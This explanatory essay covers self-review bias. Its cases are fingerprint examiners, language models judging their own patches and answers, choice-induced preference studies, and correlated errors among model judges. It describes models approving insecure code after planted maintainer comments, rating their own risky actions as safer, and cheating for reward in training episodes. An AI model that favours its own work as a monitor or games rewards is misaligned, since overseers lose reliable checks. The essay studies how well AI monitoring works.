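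A second person's advantage comes partly from differences in skill. Ulery and colleagues point out that the most error-prone examiners make a disproportionate share of the false exclusions, so a colleague picked at random will usually be better than the person who made the mistake. For unusually careful examiners, a random colleague might catch no more errors than they would by rechecking their own work after a long delay.

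Both kinds of check also raise false alarms. In the retest, examiners changed 44 of 470 correct exclusions, or 9.4%, to no conclusion. Suppose a laboratory asks its examiners to repeat 1,000 exclusions, 50 of which are wrong. At these rates, they would change 35 of the wrong exclusions and 89 of the correct ones, so only 28% of the exclusions they changed would have been wrong. Many of the disagreements in the firearms study could also have been about correct conclusions.

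The delay may not need to be as long as seven months. When examiners saw the same latent print twice within the initial test, typically about a week apart, they gave the same answer about whether it was good enough for an identification 92.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% after seven months. Most of the inconsistency had appeared within about a week, though Ulery and colleagues didn't test whether examiners would also reverse false exclusions that quickly.

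These results apply to examiners who don't know they are checking themselves. Someone who reopens a signed report knows the earlier conclusion and may have a reputation to protect. The FBI laboratory was in this position in April 2004, when Spanish police reported that their comparison of the print with Mayfield's was negative. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish police disagreed, the FBI's examiners said they were "absolutely confident" in the identification. The Inspector General's office concluded that the laboratory should first have learned the full basis for the disagreement, then given the prints to an examiner who had not yet committed to a conclusion.

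## Do language models judge their own past outputs too leniently?

Fingerprint examiners who unknowingly rechecked their own work after seven months repeated about 30% of their false exclusions. A similar test on a language model needs no delay, because the model works only from the text in the current conversation. If researchers paste an old answer into a new conversation, the model has no record of having written it. They can therefore control the information a model has about its original decision much more tightly than they could with a person.

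In a self-audit, the model can rate its answer in the same reply or in a later turn, after a follow-up question. The developer can also open a fresh context and present the answer as text from the user. Follow-up questions are tempting because they are easy to program and can be cheaper, since the computer can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation.

### The same action in a different place

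Khullar and colleagues compared these arrangements across ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one task, the models wrote patches (code changes) for real software bugs, then rated how correct each patch was. The researchers ran the software's tests to find out which patches worked. They used bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that many patches would be plausible but wrong.

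AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The share of pairs that GPT-5 ranked in the wrong order, again counting ties as half, therefore rose from 1% to 8% and 11%.

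The AUROC fell from 0.99 when GPT-5 rated its own work because its ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. A developer can't undo that by changing the pass mark. If GPT-5 had added two points to every rating of its own work, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.99, and raising the pass mark would have fixed the problem.

A fall of 0.1 in AUROC can greatly reduce the share of bad patches a reviewer catches. Suppose the ratings of good and bad patches follow two bell curves of equal width, and the reviewer rejects everything below a pass mark that 5% of good patches miss. With an AUROC of 0.99, the reviewer catches 95% of the bad patches. With 0.92 it catches 63%, and with 0.89 only 54%. These figures are rough, because the real ratings didn't follow such neat curves.

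Another task tested whether models would object to insecure code they had written. The researchers planted comments in a project's files that appeared to come from a maintainer and encouraged unsafe practices, such as running unchecked commands. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted instruction, then asked the model whether to approve each one. In one setting, approval was five times as likely when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own. Every patch was insecure, so every approval was a mistake. The ratio doesn't show how common these approvals were, since an increase from 1% to 5% and one from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

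In the simulated email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes cut its risk rating for a leak from 9 or 10 to 0. Ratings also jumped the other way, but five to ten times less often, so random variation can't explain most of the reversals. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports a milder example. After the researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

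Simply telling a model who wrote a patch made little difference to its rating. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in a fresh context and told each model that it had written them, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote them. A model's average ratings in the three conditions typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it rated a patch didn't consistently reduce the bias.

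Shared errors can't explain the fall in AUROC, because the same model did the rating in every arrangement. If GPT-5 couldn't tell that a patch was wrong, it would have missed the problem in a fresh context too.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a similar pattern when models have to correct a mistake and not just rate it. Models often fixed an error in outside text but left the identical error alone in their own reply. The average "blind spot", a measure of this difference, was 64.5%. Forcing the reply to continue with a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were usually able to fix the mistake. The proposed explanation is that their training contained few examples of writers correcting their own errors.

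### Why tests on other models' outputs miss the bias

Developers usually test a reviewing model on fixed examples written by people or other models. Khullar and colleagues found that such a test can fail to detect a model's leniency toward its own outputs. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even when the conversation presented the patches as Claude's own.

That comparison changes the reviewer as well as the author, so it would prove little by itself. But the researchers also tried many pairings of writer and reviewer, and ratings were inflated mainly when one model did both jobs. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that the fresh-context prompt invites harsher ratings, because a harsher prompt should lower the ratings of everyone's patches. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers, but the researchers don't know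 how.

A developer who sets the pass mark using other models' patches will therefore let through more bad code than expected once the model starts reviewing its own. The test may even make most models look too hard on themselves. In an experiment with fixed essays on ethical dilemmas, seven of the ten models gave higher harm ratings on average when the conversation presented an essay as their own, and three gave lower ratings. The shifts ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B.

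A test with fixed examples can reveal self-attribution bias, though it can't rule it out. The researchers gave every model the same 200 computer-use scenarios, half of which involved phishing or scam emails, and the models still tended to rate the actions as less risky when they appeared as their own.

This may help to explain a disappointing result for fresh contexts. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had a model review 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which is

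F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R),

where R is the share of errors found and P is the share of objections that were correct. A fresh-context review scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original conversation. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper had reported a clear advantage for the fresh context, but this came from the first of three runs.

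Song planted the errors, so the model was not looking for its own mistakes, and the experiment may have missed much of the bias that Khullar and colleagues found. A fresh context also removes useful information. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026), which uses the same data, points out that the fresh reviewer could not see the original request. Without the request, it is harder to judge whether a document does what the user wanted.

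Repeating the review in the same conversation was clearly worse, with an F1 of 21.7%. *When Does a Second Model Help* describes a follow-up experiment in which a second round of review increased false alarms by 62%. A developer who asks the model to look again after a weak self-audit may just get more objections to good work.

Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were short and simple. They didn't study agents that work through many turns, or software that condenses long conversations to save space. The bias could be stronger after an agent has built an hour's work on an early mistake, or weaker if a summary no longer resembles the model's own writing. The experiments may also understate the bias, because the models hadn't produced some of the actions they rated as their own. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025.

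### When the model can see its first answer

In these experiments, the model always saw the action it was judging. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the model can't see its earlier answer. The researchers gave Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers. The model answered, then got a chance to change its mind. In half the conditions it could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

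The second prompt also included advice that the researchers had invented and attributed to another model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blank, and the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as anything from 50% to 100%.

Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. The gap was widest when the advice disagreed with the answer, with Gemma changing 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Judging from the averages, it changed about 12% of hidden answers in that condition, although blank advice gave it no new information. Those changes presumably came from small differences in the prompt and randomness in how models choose words.

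A model may keep its first answer because the answer is good, so the researchers also looked at confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to each option. When the answer was hidden and the advice blank, Gemma's confidence in its first choice was almost exactly what the evidence justified. It was 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible, even though seeing the answer again gave no new evidence that it was right. Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to see an option more favourably once they have chosen it.

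The researchers tested whether the model was just copying its earlier answer without rereading the question. They gave Gemma a task it always got right, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes showed it the wrong choice as its own first answer. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers but only 8.8% of the right ones, so it was not just copying. It still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, partly because the advice sometimes supported the wrong choice.

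The same model also gave up its answers too easily when someone disagreed. Suppose it is 80% confident in b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says a. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in b should fall to

(0.8 · 0.3) / (0.8 · 0.3 + 0.2 · 0.7) ≈ 63%,

a drop of 17 points, so it should still answer b. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's actual drops after contrary advice were on average 2.58 times the correct size. A drop that large would take it from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch. Supporting advice had close to the correct effect, at 1.095 times the ideal change.

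An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information. Gemma still usually switched its answer when such an adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

Many of these changes turned right answers into wrong ones. The questions were meant to be hard enough that the model would get about 75% right. If it got 75% right and then reversed 85% of its answers, at least 60% of all its answers must have gone from right to wrong. Seeing its first answer protected Gemma from some of this damage, because one bias partly offset the other. Hiding the original decision therefore may not always improve a self-audit.

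An auditor can therefore get agreement or disagreement from the same model by changing the prompt. The model will probably agree with a visible answer when neutrally asked to reconsider it, but may retract the answer when the request mentions a critic. Such a retraction is weak evidence that the answer was wrong.

GPT-4o and o1-preview also preferred answers they could see. These models are old, and answering questions with two options is very different from reviewing a patch or a long report, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over. But the experiment separates the effect of seeing a decision from the effect of new evidence unusually well.

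### Own errors in medical images

A fresh context can remove the influence of the earlier conversation, but it can't give the model knowledge it lacks. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a problem that is. Six openly available models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context, where it saw the image, the question and the proposed answer, but not the correct one.

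On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and they accepted right answers only somewhat more often. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, was between 52% and 60% on the five datasets. Coin flips would score 50%. In one of the study's experiments, the average starting accuracy was 41%. At roughly these acceptance rates, a model with that accuracy would accept about three quarters of its own answers.

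A model that approves nearly everything would get similar results without favouring itself. The researchers therefore had all six models judge every model's wrong answers, including their own, without telling them which model had written each one. This produced 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers. They adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how convincing each model's mistakes are to all the judges.

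All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. If a model accepts 60% of other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 78% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means it accepts 93%.

A model might accept its own errors more often because it tends to accept its own answers, right or wrong. To test this, Jin and colleagues collected 1,200 answers, half of them right, and had all six models judge each one. The last two columns below show how much more often, in percentage points, each model accepted its own answers than other models' answers, after adjusting for differences between models and datasets.

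| Model | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

On average, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often and their own right answers 10.5 points more often. About three fifths of the extra acceptance of wrong answers therefore also occurs with right answers. The remaining 7.1 points are specific to errors (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). The difference between wrong and right answers wasn't statistically significant for any single model after correction for multiple tests. MedGemma, which had by far the largest odds ratio, favoured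 its own right and wrong answers about equally.

A model's general preference for its own answers raises the audit's agreement rate without making the audit better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its extra leniency toward its own errors makes the audit worse at this, lowering Youden's J by about 7 points when a model checks its own answers instead of another model's.

"Lenient" may be the wrong word for this, though. A model typically gives the answer it finds most plausible, and if it misreads the image the same way when judging that answer, it will find the answer plausible again, even if it has no preference for its own work. The researchers can't say how much of the effect comes from such shared errors and how much from features like writing style. *How far models prefer their own text once such differences are controlled for* is a separate and disputed question.

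Hiding the earlier answer didn't solve the problem either. When the models retried problems they had gotten wrong, without seeing that answer, the new answer matched or was compatible with the old error 79.0% of the time. In a separate scoring of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new answers were right. The fingerprint examiners repeated far fewer of their false exclusions, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

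When the audit accepted an answer whenever the model's second attempt agreed with it, it accepted more errors on all five datasets than when it asked the model directly. On SLAKE, the rate at which it accepted errors rose from 68% to 95%. Hiding the first conclusion stops a checker from deferring to it, but when the checker is a copy of the decider, most of the agreement may not come from deference.

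False acceptances can also accumulate if the model uses its own verdicts to try to improve its answers. After five rounds of answering and checking, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and the checker had approved them. Only 1.5% to 5.9% had become right, and average accuracy had fallen from 41.2% to 38.6%.

These were small models answering a difficult kind of question. In a comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower on general images than on medical ones. GPT-5 could tell its good patches from its bad ones almost perfectly in a fresh context, and the contrast is probably mostly due to differences in the models' knowledge. A fresh context helps a lot when the earlier conversation keeps a model from detecting a mistake it could otherwise detect, but much less when the model would make the same mistake again.

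### Newer models and same-family grading

More recent evidence suggests that naming the author can matter after all. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on texts labelled with an author. All ten scored texts labelled as their own higher than texts labelled as another model's. Six both raised scores under their own label and lowered them under another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 only the decrease.

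This contradicts Khullar and colleagues less than it seems to. They found that stated authorship typically moved average ratings by less than half a point out of 10, so a small but consistent effect is still possible. In addition, their models were rating the security of code, and an author's name is less likely to sway ratings of security than ratings of qualities such as originality.

Anthropic runs a similar test on its own models, because a Claude model that graded other Claude models leniently would be a poor safeguard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes the test. Claude graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading users or acting without permission, and was told that either Claude or another company's model had produced them. Mythos 5.1 scored the same transcript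 more leniently when told that Claude was responsible, but the difference was only 0.1 points out of 10. It was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind.

Anthropic included a similar test in its card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of that card, the bias was below 0.2 points for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and larger for the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

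A bias of 0.1 points suggests that the label has little effect on average, but the label is probably the least important way a model's authorship can affect its verdict. The test doesn't put the transcript in the grader's own earlier turn, where Khullar and colleagues found the large effects. It also can't detect mistakes that Claude models share, since a grader that can't recognize a problem will miss it whichever company's name is on the transcript. An average can also hide rare but large errors. If one grade in 100 moved by ten points and the rest stayed the same, the average shift would be 0.1, though nothing in the card suggests this happened.

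Shared mistakes matter because Anthropic relies on Claude models for much of this work. Claude Opus 4.8 read transcripts from the training of Mythos 5.1 to find episodes in which the model cheated, for example by looking for hidden answers. In a large group of coding tasks, it found that cheating had earned a reward in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. If Opus 4.8 misses the same fraction of cheating by every model, the true rates are higher but the improvement is real. If Mythos 5.1 cheats in ways that the older Opus 4.8 can't recognise, part of the measured improvement could be false.

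Anthropic reports a roughly similar problem elsewhere in the same card. It had used older models to test its computer-use training tasks for loopholes, and they missed some that more capable models later found. After staff noticed that certain tasks rewarded destructive actions, a fuller audit flagged about half of the computer-use tasks as having accessible loopholes or encouraging their use. Using an older model from the same family as the checker avoids a literal self-audit, but the older model may also be less capable.

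Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5 to review a draft of the card's section on alignment, which covers whether the model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 had access to the company's internal discussions, so it could look for omissions as well as errors. Anthropic asked it not to read earlier reviews of this kind. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but objected that it left out some incidents and known gaps in the testing. Anthropic agreed with its broad conclusions and explained the omissions, saying, for example, that it needed permission from outside partners to describe two of the incidents.

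These objections show that a model from the same family can find fault with its developer's account, but not how many faults it missed. Anthropic could measure how much its graders miss by borrowing the design of the medical image study. It would give Claude and other companies' models the same transcripts of known misconduct by each of them, then check whether Claude overlooks more of the misconduct by Claude.

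## How much apparent self-confirmation is a statistical artefact?

A model answers and reviews with the same knowledge, so its two judgments should usually agree even if it has no preference for its own work. To establish that a model favours its own decisions, researchers have to show that it agrees with them more often than it would if those decisions had no effect on the review.

Agreement can be high even when an evaluator's earlier decisions don't influence her later ones. Suppose someone judges 1,000 yes-or-no cases. She is right on 95% of the 800 ordinary cases but only 20% of the 200 misleading ones, so she makes 800 right decisions and 200 wrong ones. Months later, having forgotten her answers, she judges every case again with the same chances of being right. On average, she repeats 730 of the right decisions and 130 of the wrong ones. She therefore agrees with 86% of her earlier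 decisions, although only 80% of them were right, and endorses 65% of her mistakes.

An auditor who didn't know what she had decided might wrongly conclude that she was defending her mistakes. Her audit is still poor because it detects only 35% of the errors.

### Do people like things more because they chose them?

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem for years. In a type of experiment that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls, a pattern called spreading. The standard explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. People who have given up something attractive supposedly feel better if they decide it wasn't so attractive. If this is right, a manager who chooses between two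 similar proposals will later see a larger difference between them than she did when she chose.

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that spreading can appear even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose someone rates two posters 5 out of 10, but her true values for them are 5.5 and 4.5. Ratings are a little random, and this time the randomness hid the difference. She then chooses the better poster 80% of the time. Her second ratings average 5.5 and 4.5, so the chosen poster is one point ahead when she chose the better one and one point behind when she didn't. On average, the chosen poster leads by

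0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · (−1) = 0.6 points.

The gap was zero before the choice, and her opinion of the posters never changed. In general, if the true values differ by d and she picks the better item with probability p, the spurious spreading is (2p − 1) · d. It disappears if she chooses by coin flip, because her choice is then unrelated to which poster she likes more.

Chen and Risen use the same reasoning to reinterpret an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom on young children and monkeys. The researchers found three items, A, B and C, that a child seemed to like equally. Children who had chosen A over B then had to choose between B and C, and they took B 37% of the time. This is no evidence that rejecting B made it less attractive, because a child whose preferences never changed would take B about a third of the time. If the child had slight preferences all along, there are six possible orders,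 and choosing A over B leaves three: ABC, ACB and CAB. C beats B in two of them.

The artefact also reproduces a difference between hard and easy choices that dissonance theory predicts. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people whose true preferences never changed. Hard choices between equally rated items produced spreading, while easy choices between a liked and a disliked item produced almost none. Many researchers had taken this difference as support for dissonance theory, because an easy choice leaves little to justify. In the simulation, the difference arises because an easy choice adds little information about preferences to the first ratings.

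Chen and Risen also offered a proof that spreading must appear under three mild assumptions: ratings reflect preferences, choices reflect them too, and ratings contain some error. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, though part of it survives. For example, suppose two items receive ratings of 7 and 5 partly by luck, and their true values are 6.5 and 5.5. If people nearly always choose the first, the gap between the chosen and rejected items shrinks from 2 points to about 1 when the items are rated again, which is the opposite of spreading. The poster example isn't affected, because its two ratings start out equal.

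### Experiments that remove the artefact

Chen and Risen's own experiments changed the order of the choice and the second ranking. In the first experiment, 80 people ranked 15 art prints twice. Half ranked the prints, chose between their 7th and 9th, and then ranked them all again, as in the usual experiment. The other half made the same choice only after the second ranking, and didn't know they would be asked to choose. Any spreading in the second group can't be a reaction to the choice, so it provides the baseline.

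| | Choice before the second ranking | Choice after the second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (80 people) | 2.20 ranks | 1.75 ranks |
| Second experiment (100 people) | 1.94 ranks | 0.94 ranks |

In the first experiment, most of the spreading appeared even when the choice came last, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Participants made 12 choices and knew they would receive only one of the posters they picked, so perhaps they had little to justify. In the second experiment, participants expected to receive the print they chose. About half of the spreading disappeared when the choice came last, although the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

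This baseline could be too high if people feel obliged to choose the print they have just ranked higher. Chen and Risen found little sign of that in the first experiment. Among people who chose last, 10% made a choice that contradicted their second ranking, compared with 13% of people who chose earlier.

Other researchers use blind choices, for example by telling participants they have made a subliminal choice when a computer has picked at random. The label "chosen" then carries no information about participants' preferences, so any spreading can't come from the artefact. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, report that such studies typically still find spreading, but distrust the evidence because it relies on deception and hypothetical choices.

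Alós-Ferrer and Granic ran a large test with real money. Each participant chose between a target lottery and an alternative that was randomly made clearly better or clearly worse. Almost everyone could be expected to take the better one, so chance determined whether a participant chose or rejected the target. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery. They took the target about equally often whether they had chosen or rejected it before. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* also reports an experiment that found no change in preferences.

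The broader evidence favours a real effect. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies designed to avoid the artefact, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and the researchers found no evidence that unpublished null results explained it. If spreading follows a bell curve, the average person who has just made a choice shows more of it than about 66% of a control group.

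The lottery result contradicts this less than it seems to, because when one lottery is plainly better, the chooser gives up nothing and has nothing to justify. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say that hard choices, which involve trade-offs, are a separate question. The decisions that organisations audit are more often hard ones, so the meta-analysis is probably the better guide. But that analysis measures how much people like things, and an auditor judging whether a loan was sound may be less easily swayed.

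### Comparing a model's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers

Research on language models has had to deal with the same confusion. A common test asks a model to compare its own answer with a reference answer from another model, and counts how often it votes for its own. A strong model may deserve most of those votes. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, call a vote for its own answer legitimate self-preference if that answer is better and illegitimate if it is worse. They write the model's overall bias, which is the share of votes it gives itself minus the share it deserves, as

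bias = (1 − a) · I − a · (1 − L),

where a is how often its answer is better, I is the chance that it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and L is the chance that it does so when its answer is better. The two kinds of mistake can cancel out. If a = 0.7, L = 0.8 and I = 0.5, the bias is only 0.01, even though the model votes for half of its inferior answers.

For this reason, several researchers have focused on I. But a high I doesn't prove favouritism either, because it covers only questions on which the model did badly. A model that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to recognise a good answer to it, and a model that voted by coin flip would have an I of 50%.

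Roytburg and colleagues therefore added what they call an evaluator quality baseline. For each question where the judging model's answer was worse than the reference, they found another model's answer that was also worse, and had the judge compare that one with the same reference. The excess self-preference is

T = average of [s(own worse answer) − s(other model's worse answer)],

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the answer in brackets over the reference. They showed the judge each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

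They tested 16 models on nine datasets. The table below gives results for five of the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The middle column is the first column minus the reported excess.

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for other models' wrong answers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
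| Gemma 2 27B | 43.2% | 42.3% | 0.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 points |

Gemma 2 27B was misled about as easily by other models' mistakes as by its own. Without this baseline, it would appear to favour itself on more than two fifths of the questions it got wrong.

The results cover 54 combinations of judge and dataset. Excluding four on news summaries leaves 50, in which the judges voted for their own worse answers 38.8% of the time on average, with an average excess of 4.8 points over the baseline. Correcting for the baseline reduced measured self-preference by an average of 89.6%. The paper's abstract gives this figure as the share of self-preference that remains after the correction, but the results table supports the main text, which gives it as the share removed.

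That average includes reductions of more than 100%, which occurred when a judge favoured other models' wrong answers over its own. Capping each reduction at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. On the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for those of other models.

Some self-preference remains after the correction, though. The excess was positive and statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations, compared with about three expected by chance, and it tended to be greater in larger models. The correction also changed the ranking of models. On a set of coding problems, Qwen2.5 72B had one of the lowest rates of voting for its own failed programs before the correction and the largest excess after it, so a developer who relied on the uncorrected rates might try to fix the wrong model.

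Two answers can both be worse than the reference without being equally convincing to the judge. Roytburg and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the comparison using only other models' responses that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Three of 11 judges still favoured their own responses, by roughly 8 to 13 points. Something about the reasoning or style must have mattered to those three, since the conclusion was the same.

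The medical image study by Jin and colleagues already compared models' leniency toward their own errors with their leniency toward other models' errors, so the baseline doesn't account for that result.

### Self-preference on objective criteria

Developers increasingly grade answers with rubrics, lists of yes-or-no criteria that ought to leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on criteria a computer can check, such as whether a reply contains no commas or whether a program passes a particular test. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failures by the average rate at which it wrongly passed failures by models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

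On the programming tests, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. It wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models. The ratio was 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but slightly below 1 for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 235B. On the simpler instruction-following criteria, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so.

GPT-5's programs passed about 94% of the tests, so the failures that remained were probably subtle. Weaker models' programs also failed in obvious ways, which are easier to catch. Pombal and colleagues tried several ways of making the comparison fairer:

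- They grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, but in the easiest it passed none of its own failures.
- They compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratios were between 5 and 12.
- They compared outputs that the judge found equally predictable, in case it was simply favouring familiar text. Among the most predictable quarter, the average ratio for nine openly available models was still 1.5.

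These controls make it unlikely that difficulty alone explains GPT-5's result. They don't rule out shared errors, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. GPT-5 may miss a special case both when writing a program and when judging it, yet detect an unrelated bug in another model's program.

Pombal and colleagues also tested whether the nine openly available judges could identify their own outputs. On the programming tests, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. The ratios were 1.01 and 0.78 on a medical benchmark, and 1.16 and 1.09 on the instruction-following criteria, where the difference could easily be due to chance.

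The programming result suggests that recognition matters, but the researchers didn't control which outputs the judges recognised. A judge might be more likely to claim a program as its own if the program looks correct to it. It would then pass the programs it claimed more often than the others, even if believing it had written them had no effect on its verdicts.

On the instruction-following criteria, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% with low, medium or high reasoning effort, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. The higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning made it more biased, because the ratio also rises if a judge gets better at catching every model's mistakes but improves less on its own. For example, if a judge went from passing 40% of its own failures and 40% of other models' to passing 16% and 10%, its ratio would rise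 from 1 to 1.6 even though it had become much less lenient toward itself.

### Keeping the action the same

The studies by Roytburg and Pombal compare a model's own outputs with different outputs by other models, so they have to worry about whether the outputs are equally hard to judge. An experiment can avoid this by showing the same model the same output twice and changing only how it is presented, as Khullar and colleagues did when they moved a patch from the user's message to the model's own earlier turn. Write r(x, own) for the rating when action x appears as the model's own, and r(x, user) for the rating when the user presents it. The effect is

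average of [r(x, own) − r(x, user)].

The quality of the action, the difficulty of judging it and the model's knowledge are the same in both ratings, so shared errors cancel out. Random variation in the ratings doesn't favour either presentation, so it averages out.

Selecting unusual cases doesn't bias the comparison between presentations either. In one test, Khullar and colleagues kept only insecure patches, so the result may not apply to ordinary patches, but the model rated the same patches under both presentations. In the usual rate-choose-rate experiment, by contrast, each person's own choice determines which poster counts as chosen. If researchers instead tossed a coin to decide which poster to describe as a person's choice, their second ratings would not, on average, shift towards that poster over the other unless the description itself had changed their opinion.

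## Does a different model, or one with tools, give an independent check?

A developer who worries that a model favours its own answers can have another company's model check them. But companies train their models in similar ways on much the same text, so the second model may share many of the first one's errors.

### How many mistakes does a second model miss?

Suppose two models each get a fraction e of two-option questions wrong, and write ρ for the correlation between their errors. When one of them is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too is

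e + ρ · (1 − e).

An evaluator that is wrong 8% of the time misses 8% of the decider's mistakes if ρ = 0 and all of them if ρ = 1.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better response in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for judges in which one response in each pair is known to be better. The models were right 92% of the time on average. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At these rates, an evaluator from another company would miss about 60% of the deciding model's mistakes.

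Small models with openly available weights made more independent errors, with an average correlation of only 0.07 with the errors of leading models. But the small models were right on just 66% of the pairs. The table shows roughly what these averages imply for a decider that is right 92% of the time. The first column is hypothetical.

| | Independent evaluator, 92% accurate | Leading model from another company | Small open-weight model |
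|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 85% | 94% | 65% |
| Wrong decisions flagged | 92% | 40% | 55% |
| Right decisions flagged | 8% | 4% | 33% |
| Objections that are correct | 50% | 50% | 13% |

The small model catches more mistakes than the leading one, but about seven in eight of its objections are false, so a good evaluator has to be competent as well as different from the decider.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average verdict is about as precise as that of

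n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

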